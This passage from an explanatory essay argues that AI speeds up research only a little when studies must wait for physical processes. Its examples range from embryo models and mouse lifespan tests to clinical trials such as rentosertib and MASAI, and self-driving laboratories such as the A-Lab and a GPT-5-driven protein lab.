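This saves most of the waiting and uses human cells, which matters if the variant behaves differently in mice. It can't show whether the vertebrae would be misshapen, because none form in the dish. Even if the clock ran normally, the team couldn't rule out the variant, because it might act at a later stage.

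Replacing mouse tissue with human tissue can also make an experiment take longer, because human cells develop more slowly than mouse cells. Researchers who use human neurons must wait weeks or months for them to mature.

Organoids also lack the rest of the body, so some researchers put them into animals. Delange (2026), in *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice*, reports that human brain organoids grew and connected with the nervous system in mice engineered to lack a cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. But this method requires animals again, and human tissue connected to a mouse's nervous system is still not a human brain.

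### Models of the embryo

Stem cells can also form blastoids, structures that resemble a whole human embryo about five days after fertilisation. NexoScience's *Human blastoid models* (2026) reports that an Australian team compared four kinds of blastoid with a map of more than 14,000 cells from real embryos. None matched completely. Two contained all three of the embryo's main cell types, but in the others many of the cells resembled nothing in a real embryo, and one kind lacked a cell type entirely. A blastoid that looks perfect under the microscope can therefore give misleading results.

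In June 2026 a Chinese team published the Disc-Gastruloid (Du 2026, *Chinese scientists reveal earliest stages of organ formation*), a model of a later stage, in which a flat disc of cells folds and sorts itself into the layers that form the organs. According to 陆 (2026), in *世界首个人类胚盘样原肠模型构建成功，为器官再生研究提供了全新平台*, more than 80 per cent of the discs continued to develop when the team let them float freely. They formed the beginnings of a spinal cord and gut, and a primitive heart region that beat rhythmically. Their main cell types closely resembled those of a human embryo at about 21 days.

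Embryo models save time mainly by improving access. Human embryos are scarce, and nobody can watch the third week of development inside the womb. A laboratory can make many copies of a model and alter a gene in some of them, which raises throughput. Cycle time probably improves much less, because the cells still develop at roughly a human pace.

A model of the third week is also hard to check, because researchers have so few real embryos of that age for comparison. AI can compare the two cell by cell, but it can't supply the missing embryos. (Models that exist purely as computer programs have the same need for real data.)

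Ethical guidelines also limit research with human embryo models. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) updated its guidelines on these models in August 2025. According to PET's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models*, the update requires wider oversight of this research and forbids using the models for ectogenesis, or growing a fetus outside the womb.

### The 14-day rule

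Real human embryos face a stricter limit. Since 1990, British law has allowed researchers to keep them in the laboratory for at most 14 days, and many other countries have adopted the same limit. The primitive streak, a groove that marks where the body's axis will form, appears around day 14.

For decades the 14-day rule did not limit research in practice. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, recalls that for most of that time nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. Several groups have since reached 12 or 13 days, and the law now stops experiments that look increasingly feasible.

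The 14-day limit on human embryo research blocks study of embryos during the next two weeks, when the organs begin to form and the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Researchers have very little donated tissue from this period, but from about day 28 they can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions. Greely suggests setting the limit according to when donated tissue becomes available, which would allow research through the first four or five weeks.

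In 2021 the ISSCR dropped its blanket opposition to growing human embryos in the lab beyond 14 days. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an influential British ethics body, recommended raising the UK's legal limit to 30 days, under strict conditions. It argued that the research could lead to fewer miscarriages, more successful IVF and a better understanding of developmental conditions. According to 许 (2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, the council's working group also considered 56 days, but members of the public were less supportive of that limit.

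The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut objects that the prospect of discoveries doesn't justify removing an ethical boundary. He points out that society forbids some experiments on people even when they would certainly produce valuable knowledge and the subjects agree. This is a disagreement about values, so better AI won't settle it. Convincing embryo models might make it less pressing, though, by reducing the need for real embryos.

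It is unclear whether British lawmakers will accept the recommendation, and until they do the limit remains 14 days. Under the Council's proposal, each team would have to justify its own time limit, and the regulator would approve and monitor it. An AI could draft that justification in minutes, but it would not make the embryo develop faster.

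## Which other research must wait years for an answer?

A mouse embryo develops in about three weeks, but the mouse takes more than two years to grow old. Studies of ageing, chronic disease, evolution and the wear of materials depend on changes that take years or decades. AI can help researchers decide what to test and interpret the results, but in most of these studies that work takes only a small part of the time.

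### Mouse lifespans

The Interventions Testing Program, a project of the US National Institute on Aging (NIA), looks for drugs that make mice live longer. Researchers propose drugs every year, and three laboratories feed the chosen ones to genetically varied mice of both sexes. One lifespan test takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000 (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*).

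The mice that entered the programme in 2021 received six new drugs. Strong, Nelson and colleagues published the results in September 2025 in *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone*. Half of the untreated males had died by 794 days and half of the untreated females by 870. A tenth of each sex was still alive at about 1,070 days, or almost three years.

The three drugs in the paper's title lengthened the lives of males but not females. Epicatechin, a substance in cocoa, and halofuginone made no difference to survival until after midlife, so a test that stopped at midlife would have missed both effects. Mitoglitazone might have looked like the best of the three in a shorter test, because its benefit faded with age. It raised the median lifespan of males by about 9 per cent, but the longest-lived tenth did not live significantly longer.

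AI could help by picking better drugs to test. Strong and colleagues count 14 successes among the first 60 agents tested. Austad and colleagues give a lower success rate for experts' suggestions, under 20 per cent, and see no evidence yet that language models do better. If AI tripled the success rate, the programme would find three times as many useful drugs with the same number of mice, but each test would still take three to four years.

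The long wait also makes it hard to train an AI for this job, because a model that proposes a drug for mice born today would not get a score until around 2030. Austad and colleagues add that few drugs are known to extend the lives of mice, and none to slow ageing in people, so a model has very few successes to learn from. They hope that early signs of slow ageing will one day replace full lifespan tests, but have yet to show that these signs predict how long an animal lives.

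### Two monkey studies that disagreed

Rhesus monkeys age much as people do. Their median lifespan in captivity is about 26 years, and a few reach 40. Two American teams set out to learn whether monkeys stay healthier on less food, as mice do. The National Institute on Aging began its study in 1987 and eventually enrolled 121 monkeys. The University of Wisconsin followed in 1989 with 76.

Wisconsin later reported that monkeys on the restricted diet lived longer, while the NIA found no significant effect. In *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys*, Mattison, Colman and colleagues (2017) compared the two teams' records up to July 2015 to find out why their results differed. At any given time, Wisconsin's normally fed monkeys were dying at almost twice the rate of the restricted ones.

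The two studies gave their comparison monkeys quite different "normal" diets. Wisconsin let its monkeys eat as much as they wanted during the day, and table sugar made up 45 per cent of their carbohydrates. The NIA gave its monkeys measured portions with less than 7 per cent sugar, and they generally weighed less than Wisconsin's. The NIA's comparison monkeys may already have been getting some of the benefit of eating less, which would have made the restricted diet's added benefit smaller.

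Other differences made the comparison harder. Some NIA monkeys started the diet as juveniles, while all of Wisconsin's were adults. Twelve of the 44 NIA females that started young died of complications of endometriosis, a disease of the tissue that lines the womb. In 2015, 28 years after the NIA study began, 38 per cent of its monkeys that had started young were still alive, so the result was still incomplete.

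Repeating the monkey studies with matched diets would take another 25 years or more, so AI might be most useful before such a study starts. If advice from AI had led the two teams to agree on a comparison diet in 1987, it could have saved decades, though nobody knew then how much the diet would matter.

### Framingham's three generations

In 1948, heart disease was the leading public health concern in the United States, and doctors knew little about its causes. The Framingham Heart Study recruited 5,209 residents of a town near Boston who had no obvious heart disease and examined them every two years to see who developed it. The organisers planned to follow them for 20 years, according to *Genetics Analysis Workshop 16 Problem 2*.

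The first four years of follow-up linked high blood pressure and high cholesterol to heart disease. The review *Erectile Dysfunction Is a Hallmark of Cardiovascular Disease* says these results appeared in 1957, nine years after the study began. Later results identified or confirmed other risks, including smoking, diabetes and physical inactivity. The study added the participants' children in 1971 and grandchildren in 2002.

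Four years of follow-up were enough to link blood pressure to heart disease because many participants were already at an age when heart disease is common. Links between early adulthood and old age take far longer to find. The youngest participants were 28 when the study began, so they didn't turn 80 until about 2000. *What is the most appropriate follow-up time* (Voutilainen, Brester and colleagues, 2023) used 35 years of records on 1,958 men in Finland to separate risk factors whose effects appear within years from those whose effects take decades.

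AI can do a great deal with records like these because the years of waiting are already over. It could test thousands of possible links in a day, or re-examine every stored scan for signs that doctors missed. Researchers can also use old cohorts to study questions the founders never asked. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for Alzheimer disease* draws on Framingham data for a study of genes and dementia, although nobody could read a person's genes when Framingham began in 1948.

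AI can't recover a measurement that nobody took. It also can't learn from any archive what 40 years on the new weight-loss drugs do to people, because nobody has taken them for that long.

### Evolution in twelve flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put *E. coli* into twelve flasks to watch the bacteria evolve. Every day since, apart from a few interruptions, someone has moved 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a little sugar. The bacteria double about 6.6 times, multiplying a hundredfold, before the sugar runs out. At that pace 1,000 generations take five months. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can later revive them and compare them with their descendants.

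The biggest surprise came in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, when the bacteria in one flask began to eat citrate, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). The liquid contains citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it as food when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* explains why this change is so rare. The first mutation gives only a weak ability to use citrate, so bacteria that have it must survive against fast-improving competitors until they gain the second mutation needed for the full ability.

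A thousand flasks would have raised the odds that one population got lucky early. They would not have brought any population to its 60,000th generation sooner, and Lenski's team needed those late generations to find out whether bacteria in a constant environment ever stop improving. Two formulas fitted the results of the first 50,000 generations fairly well:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

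Here t is the number of generations and w is fitness, the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their ancestor when the two compete. Under the first formula, fitness can never exceed 1.7007, while under the second it keeps rising without limit, though ever more slowly. At 20,000 generations, their predictions differ by only about 1 per cent.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested the two formulas on later generations of the bacteria. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first formula predicts a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent and the second a gain of 3.9 per cent. In more than 1,100 competitions between strains, the team measured a gain of 5.1 per cent, so the bacteria were still improving, and faster than either formula predicted.

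Those 20,000 generations took more than eight years to grow. An AI could have fitted both formulas in a second. The data from the first 20,000 generations already favoured the formula without a ceiling, but only the later bacteria could confirm it.

The experiment's pace is partly a human choice, because the bacteria spend much of each day with no sugar left. A robot could move them to a new flask as soon as they ran out, and might fit several transfers into a day. However, the hours without sugar are part of the environment the bacteria adapt to, so this would be a new experiment, starting from generation zero. The original had reached 82,000 generations when it restarted at Michigan State in September 2025. It is still unclear why the bacteria have lost so few of the genes they no longer need. UT Austin, which hosted the experiment from 2022 to 2025, suggests that this loss may just be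 very slow.

### Metal under load

Some tests of metals also take years. In creep, a metal part under a steady load slowly stretches, usually at high temperature, until it breaks. Pipes in power stations have to resist creep for decades, and engineers commonly design them for at least 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. Engineers measure creep by hanging a weight from a piece of the metal in a furnace and waiting for the metal to stretch. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept one piece of steel under load for about 40 years, starting in 1969.

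Engineers have a shortcut that biologists lack, because they can turn up the heat much further. For a given load, a common rule of thumb treats this quantity as constant:

T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the number of hours until the metal breaks. By this rule, a part that lasts 100,000 hours at 600 °C will last about six months at 650 °C and about 11 days at 700 °C.

The rule fails when the hotter, shorter test doesn't reproduce what happens in the slow one. In some chromium steels for power stations, new particles grew over tens of thousands of hours and used up the finer particles that had made the steel strong. Short tests had missed this, and engineers had to reduce the loads they allowed. An AI trained on short tests could easily repeat the mistake. It could still suggest better alloys and flag those likely to change over time, so that fewer would need the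 long tests.

Nuclear engineers use a similar shortcut for radiation damage. They place samples of a reactor vessel's steel closer to the core than the vessel wall is. If the samples receive radiation at three times the wall's rate, their condition after 20 years gives an idea of the wall's condition after 60. Here too, damage that builds up quickly may differ from damage that builds up slowly.

### How long clinical trials take

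New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. The rough figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and leave out the gaps between phases, which can be long.

| Phase | Main question | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are its side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
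| 3 | Does it work, and is it safe in a larger group? | 300–3,000 | 1 to 4 years |

After Phase 3, the company applies for approval. After an initial two-month check, the FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months and a priority review in six.

After a trial recruits its last patient, that patient still has to complete treatment, and some trials follow patients for months or years afterwards. Analysis and review come last. AI and better organisation can shorten recruitment, analysis and review far more easily than treatment and follow-up.

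### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company identified the target at the end of 2019. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target discovery to a candidate ready for final safety studies took about 18 months. AJMC, a medical news outlet, puts the time from the start of target discovery to the end of the first human tests at 30 months.

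Progress then slowed. In the Phase 2a trial, 54 patients received rentosertib and 17 received a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that after 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air. This is promising because the disease steadily reduces lung capacity, but 18 patients are far too few to establish that a drug works.

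Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first Phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026. That was more than four years after the first human tests ended, although the main Phase 2a result needed only 12 weeks of treatment. Much of the remaining time must have been spent recruiting patients, analysing results, raising money and planning the next trial.

*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes the company's Phase 3 plan, which aims for approval in September 2030. About 50 hospitals and clinics will enrol 320 patients, each of whom will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

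| Step | Planned end | Months | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | November 2028 | 26 | More sites; faster searches for patients |
| Treatment of the last patient | November 2029 | 12 | Only an earlier measure of success |
| Analysis | December 2029 | 1 | AI |
| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 | AI; an earlier start on the paperwork |
| Review by the regulator | September 2030 | 6 | The regulator |

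Recruitment takes more than half of the 48 months. Each site has to find only six or seven patients, about one every four months. If the company opened 150 sites at once and each recruited at the same rate, enrolment would take about nine months and approval could come almost a year and a half sooner. This would cost more, and each extra site would need contracts, trained staff and ethics approval. AI could also search medical records for suitable patients.

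The year of treatment is much harder to shorten. Even if every other step took no time, getting from the first patient to approval would still take 12 months, a quarter of the planned time.

Insilico has already removed one delay by going straight to Phase 3 in China without a Phase 2b trial, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Phase 2b trials usually test doses in more patients, so skipping one raises the risk that the Phase 3 trial fails.

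Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the early work but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The dates support this. The early work took 18 of the 129 months from the end of 2019 to the planned approval, or 14 per cent. If it would have taken four years without AI, the whole project would have lasted 159 months, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.2. Reducing the 18 months to zero would raise that factor only to about 1.4.

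AI could save more time by preventing failures. A drug that fails in Phase 3 may have taken a decade of work, and the next candidate has to start almost from the beginning. In *AI in Drug R&D* (Timmerman Report, 2026), the physician David Shaywitz describes a model he and colleagues built to compare equal improvements at different stages of drug development. Better odds of success in patients, especially around Phase 2, helped most. Yet most AI work concentrates on the earlier search for molecules, where data are plentiful.

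### A mammography trial and its ageing software

Testing an AI system on patients can take longer than building its replacement. In Sweden, the MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. In one group, two radiologists read each image, as is standard in Europe. In the other, AI marked suspicious spots and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

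The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These are often aggressive, and many were missed at screening. To count them, the researchers had to follow every woman for two years, which meant waiting until December 2024 for the last to enroll. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined.

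Some answers came much earlier. By 2023 the team could report that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, since workload can be measured as soon as the images are read. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could still explain.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a final count of 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 among 52,872 screened without it, or 12 per cent fewer per woman with AI. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial had set out to show that AI was at most 20 per cent worse, so it narrowly succeeded. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of all the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it,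 and raised no more false alarms.

By then, the trial's software was out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 past Norwegian screenings. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1 per cent with the old one. It did no better on interval cancers, giving that score to 44.5 per cent of them, compared with 45.0 per cent before. The trial's main finding may therefore still hold for the new version, but nobody has tested that in a trial.

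Archives of this kind can replace some of the waiting, because doctors already know which women developed cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The researchers then ran the system on new images at 12 sites and had to reset its threshold for raising an alarm, because the new images differed too much from the old ones. An archive also can't show how radiologists respond to the AI's advice.

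Better organisation could have made MASAI much faster. Enrolment took about 20 months, and more than a year passed between the end of follow-up and publication. If the team had enrolled the women in five months at more sites, kept the two years of follow-up, and published a month after it ended, the result would have arrived in October 2023, while version 1.7 was still current. Lund University says many Swedish regions had already begun to use AI before the final result.

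### More people or more years

Researchers measure the size of a long study in person-years, the number of people multiplied by the years of follow-up. The number of cases they can expect is:

cases = people × years × yearly rate

MASAI followed about 106,000 women for two years and found 175 interval cancers, or about 0.83 per 1,000 person-years. There were too few cases to show whether AI really reduced them by 12 per cent.

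A trial needs about 1,900 cases, by a standard formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 12 per cent reduction. Collecting that many at MASAI's rate would take 2.3 million person-years, eleven times as many as the trial had. Researchers could follow 1.15 million women for two years, or the original 106,000 for about 22 years with repeated screening. The larger trial could therefore give an answer about 20 years sooner, if enough women and clinics took part.

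Enrolling more women can't replace the two years of follow-up, because interval cancers take that long to appear. Measuring deaths takes even longer, because most women who die of breast cancer do so years after diagnosis. Following even ten million women for a year would therefore reveal little about whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Similarly, if a drug starts to prevent dementia only after five years of use, a one-year trial will find no benefit however many people join it.

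Trials can be quick when cases are common and the effect is large and immediate. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in late July 2020, enrolled about 43,000 people and had their main result in November. Because the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases, 170 infections were enough to show that it worked, and the virus was spreading so fast that these occurred within months. The companies also overlapped the trial phases, and regulators examined data as they came in. But the trial couldn't show how long the protection would last, because everyone had been vaccinated less than a year before.

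## Can automated laboratories keep up with AI's ideas?

Many scientists already have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A laboratory with more robots can test more of them each month, just as a vaccine trial can produce results sooner if more people join. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, often through the night. These laboratories can test far more ideas than people can by hand, but they save much less time when each experiment takes weeks and depends on the result of the one before.

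### How the loop works

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an automated laboratory's work as a cycle. The software starts from a summary of existing knowledge, picks the next experiment or batch of experiments, and translates its choice into instructions for the machines. Robots carry out the instructions, and instruments measure the results. The software then adds the new data to its summary and chooses again.

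*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days to search for a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water with light. The team built a robot that moved around the laboratory and used the instruments much as a chemist would, instead of automating each instrument. The recipes had ten variables, so even five settings for each would give almost 10 million possible recipes.

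The software narrowed these down by Bayesian search. It used the results so far to predict how well each untested mixture would work and how uncertain each prediction was. It then chose some mixtures because they looked promising and others because their predictions were uncertain. It could revise its predictions after every batch of 16, and it ended up with mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. But the team compared the robot's mixtures only with its own starting recipes, not with what chemists could have found in the same time.

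Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies that compared such software with a simpler strategy, such as choosing experiments at random. Their main measure is the number of experiments the simpler strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. This ratio had a median of 6 and tended to be higher when there were more variables.

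Software that needs a sixth as many experiments as random selection can still take longer. Random experiments don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough equipment could run 60 at once. If the software needs only ten, but each choice depends on the previous result, the work takes ten times as long. The software saves materials and money, but it saves time only if the laboratory couldn't have run the 60 together.

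### Counting successive rounds

For a project in which each round of experiments depends on the last, the time needed is roughly:

project time = number of successive rounds × (decision time + cycle time)

Decision time is how long it takes to study one round's results and choose the next experiments. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with two weeks of decision time and ten weeks of experiments.

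| Change | Calculation | Weeks | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × (2 + 10) | 120 | 1 |
| Instant decisions | 10 × (0 + 10) | 100 | 1.2 |
| Instant decisions and half the rounds | 5 × (0 + 10) | 50 | 2.4 |
| Instant decisions and everything tested at once | 1 × (0 + 10) | 10 | 12 |

Because experiments take up most of each round, instant decisions save little time, as Amdahl's law predicts. Cutting the number of rounds saves much more, and robots can make that possible by running more experiments in each round.

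How many more tests the team needs depends on the problem. Suppose it has to choose among four options in each of the ten rounds, which takes 40 tests in all. If the best option in one round depends on the choices before it, testing everything at once means testing every combination, or more than a million. The team could instead settle two choices per round by testing 16 combinations in each of five rounds. That takes 80 tests instead of 40 but halves the waiting. If the ten choices don't affect one another, the team can run the original 40 tests together.

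Testing everything at once also means the team can't use the results of one round to plan the next. If an early result shows that all four options for the next step are bad, a team working in rounds can think of a fifth, but a team that has already run every experiment has to start again.

The software should also account for the length of each experiment, since a quick test that yields a little information may be more useful than a slow one that yields a lot. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) treats this as one of two main problems for AI agents that run laboratories. The other is proposing a good next experiment that the equipment can perform.

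### The A-Lab's 17 days

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders, including possible battery materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the lab had to work out how to make a list of compounds predicted by computer calculations to be stable or nearly so.

For each compound, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. Other models interpreted the measurements. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software used the reactions recorded so far to propose a better recipe.

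The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. The team originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems" with the analysis. He then worked on a full critique with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. That critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

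Part of the problem is that the calculations give each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real powders different elements often share positions at random. A sample that looks like a newly predicted crystal may therefore be a disordered version that chemists already know.

In the *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team explained that by "new" it had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. The team also rechecked the X-ray data by hand. It confirmed 36 successes, found four others inconclusive and dropped one target that had been in the training data by mistake, so the corrected score is 36 out of 57. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

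In 17 days, the robots made most of the compounds the team asked for. But it took more than two years to settle what they had made, and the speed of research depends on how soon results are settled. The learning loop also contributed less than one might expect. Of the 36 confirmed compounds, 30 came from recipes based on the literature, and only six needed the loop.

The team compared the A-Lab with its list of targets, not with human chemists. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Most of that speedup must come from completing more experiments in the same period, rather than from finishing each one faster. If the robots finished each experiment 100 times as fast, one that includes a four-hour bake would take a person at least 400 hours, or more than two weeks.

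### Proteins and yeast in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes using this system to cut the cost of making proteins without living cells. The method mixes an extract of broken-up bacteria with DNA and many other ingredients. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't make. The robots prepared the rest, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing test protein each had produced.

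Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The best made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 of the best published mixture. GPT-5's contribution is hard to isolate. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when the model got internet access and the paper describing the published mixture, but by then people had also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Nobody gave a human team or a simpler search program the same robots, so the project doesn't show how much faster GPT-5 was than either.

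Each of the six rounds took about a month, although incubation normally took only 20 hours per round. The team also had to run thousands of mixtures in every round, order ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and fix equipment problems. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

The catalyst robot tested about 86 mixtures a day, compared with about 200 at Ginkgo, but it could learn from its results every four and a half hours instead of every month.

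The other biological example involves far fewer experiments. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built in Sweden to study baker's yeast. It searched about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns, combined them with chemical measurements from yeast cells, and produced 1,933 hypotheses about amino acids. Language-model agents designed the tests. Robots then grew yeast with a harmful substance, such as caffeine, and checked whether adding a nutrient changed how well the cells grew. A second nutrient served as a control, to show whether any effect was specific to the first.

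The team evaluated nine hypotheses, or about one in 215. In three cases, the nutrient changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction and the control showed that the effect was specific. For example, the amino acid arginine made caffeine more harmful. A fourth nutrient had a specific effect, but it was opposite to the prediction.

One of the three successes followed an experiment with acetic acid that contradicted its hypothesis. The data led the system to a new idea, that a substance called aminoadipate would help yeast survive formic acid, and it did, at least partly. A laboratory that had tested its whole original list at once would have needed another round to find this out.

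### Jammed racks and other limits

The A-Lab sometimes stops at night because a rack has jammed or a sample has spilled. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed and tries to fix the problem through the cameras, according to Scientific American. In the laboratory's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

Fixing problems like these often takes practical know-how that is hard to write down. In the first round of the protein project, results from some identical mixtures varied by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, but Ginkgo's staff had to test the liquids by hand and change several before the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. Without that work, GPT-5 would have been learning mostly from random variation.

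Self-driving laboratories also do only a narrow range of experiments. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and 11 of those failures came from reactions that were too slow. Chemists commonly deal with this by grinding the powder again and baking it at a higher temperature, but the software wasn't able to select those steps. When team members did them by hand, they made two more of the targets. In the protein project, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and GPT-5 chose only the mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the results cover one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see in a standard test.

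Mistakes also have worse consequences in a laboratory than on a computer. GPT-5 once made a unit-conversion error that filled every test well on a plate with nothing but two sugars. That wasted one plate, and only two of 480 designs had serious flaws. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a wrong command can also damage equipment or create a safety hazard.

Smith and colleagues write that reagents and disposable supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. Running ten times as many experiments may therefore cost nearly ten times as much.

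Animal experiments are even harder to speed up. A robot can weigh and film mice around the clock, but it can't make them breed faster. Running many more experiments in parallel would mean breeding many more animals, which ethics boards may not allow.

Ross King, who led the yeast project and built the first robot scientists, expects AI to assist scientists for now rather than replace them. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), he says people are still essential for setting priorities, interpreting the broader meaning of results and overseeing ethics.

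### Can money buy the missing capacity?

Better engineering and more money may remove many of these limits. A laboratory can buy spare robots so that one jam doesn't stop everything, and developers can program the A-Lab's software to regrind its powders. Tomašev and colleagues expect physical testing to stay expensive without major investment in scientific infrastructure, but they also point out that the price of reading a person's whole genome has dropped by several orders of magnitude. By contrast, the cost of developing each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation.

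Capacity matters most when there are many candidates. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 1,800 years to try to make all 2.2 million crystals that the AI system GNoME predicted. A thousand laboratories would need less than two years, as would a hundred that had a good way to pick the most useful tenth of the crystals and tried only those.

Investors are already funding laboratory automation. The Chinese company MegaRobo, which builds robotic systems that let AI run physical experiments, raised $200 million in November 2026, for a total of $600 million (Dotson, 2026, *China-based AI robotics biotech firm MegaRobo raises $200M to accelerate scientific discovery*). *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) cites a source reporting that Lila Sciences, an American start-up, raised $235 million in 2025 for AI and autonomous laboratories. The chip maker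 Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years on a joint AI laboratory for drug discovery.

Governments are spending too. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to connect AI models, automated facilities and data across the national laboratories, with hundreds of millions of dollars in awards. Smaller systems can cost much less. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California studies the gut microbes of cattle with a $1 million setup, one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

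These sums are evidence that investors and governments expect automated laboratories to be useful, but not that the laboratories have sped up science. The drug company Recursion can already run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, mostly by photographing cells, and several of its drugs have reached clinical trials. Yet according to Scientific American, the benefits are unproven for most of the industry.

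Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, doubts that capacity is the main problem. He thinks most Nobel-level discoveries have been "intelligence-limited", because they came from connecting separate parts of a field, and that brute force will only produce slightly better drugs. Lila sells scientific AI, so he has a reason to say this, but the formula partly supports his view. A better idea can remove whole rounds from a project, and without one, robots may only speed up failed experiments. Someone still has to test the idea, though, so a laboratory with much cleverer AI will probably want more robots too.

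### Where robots help most

The gain depends heavily on how long each round of experiments takes. Suppose people take two weeks to study each round's results and plan the next, and a self-driving laboratory does this immediately. The table shows how long ten successive rounds would take if the experiments themselves took as long as before.

| Experiment | Cycle time | Ten rounds with people deciding | Ten rounds with instant decisions | Speed-up factor |
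|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | Half a day | 145 days | 5 days | 29 |
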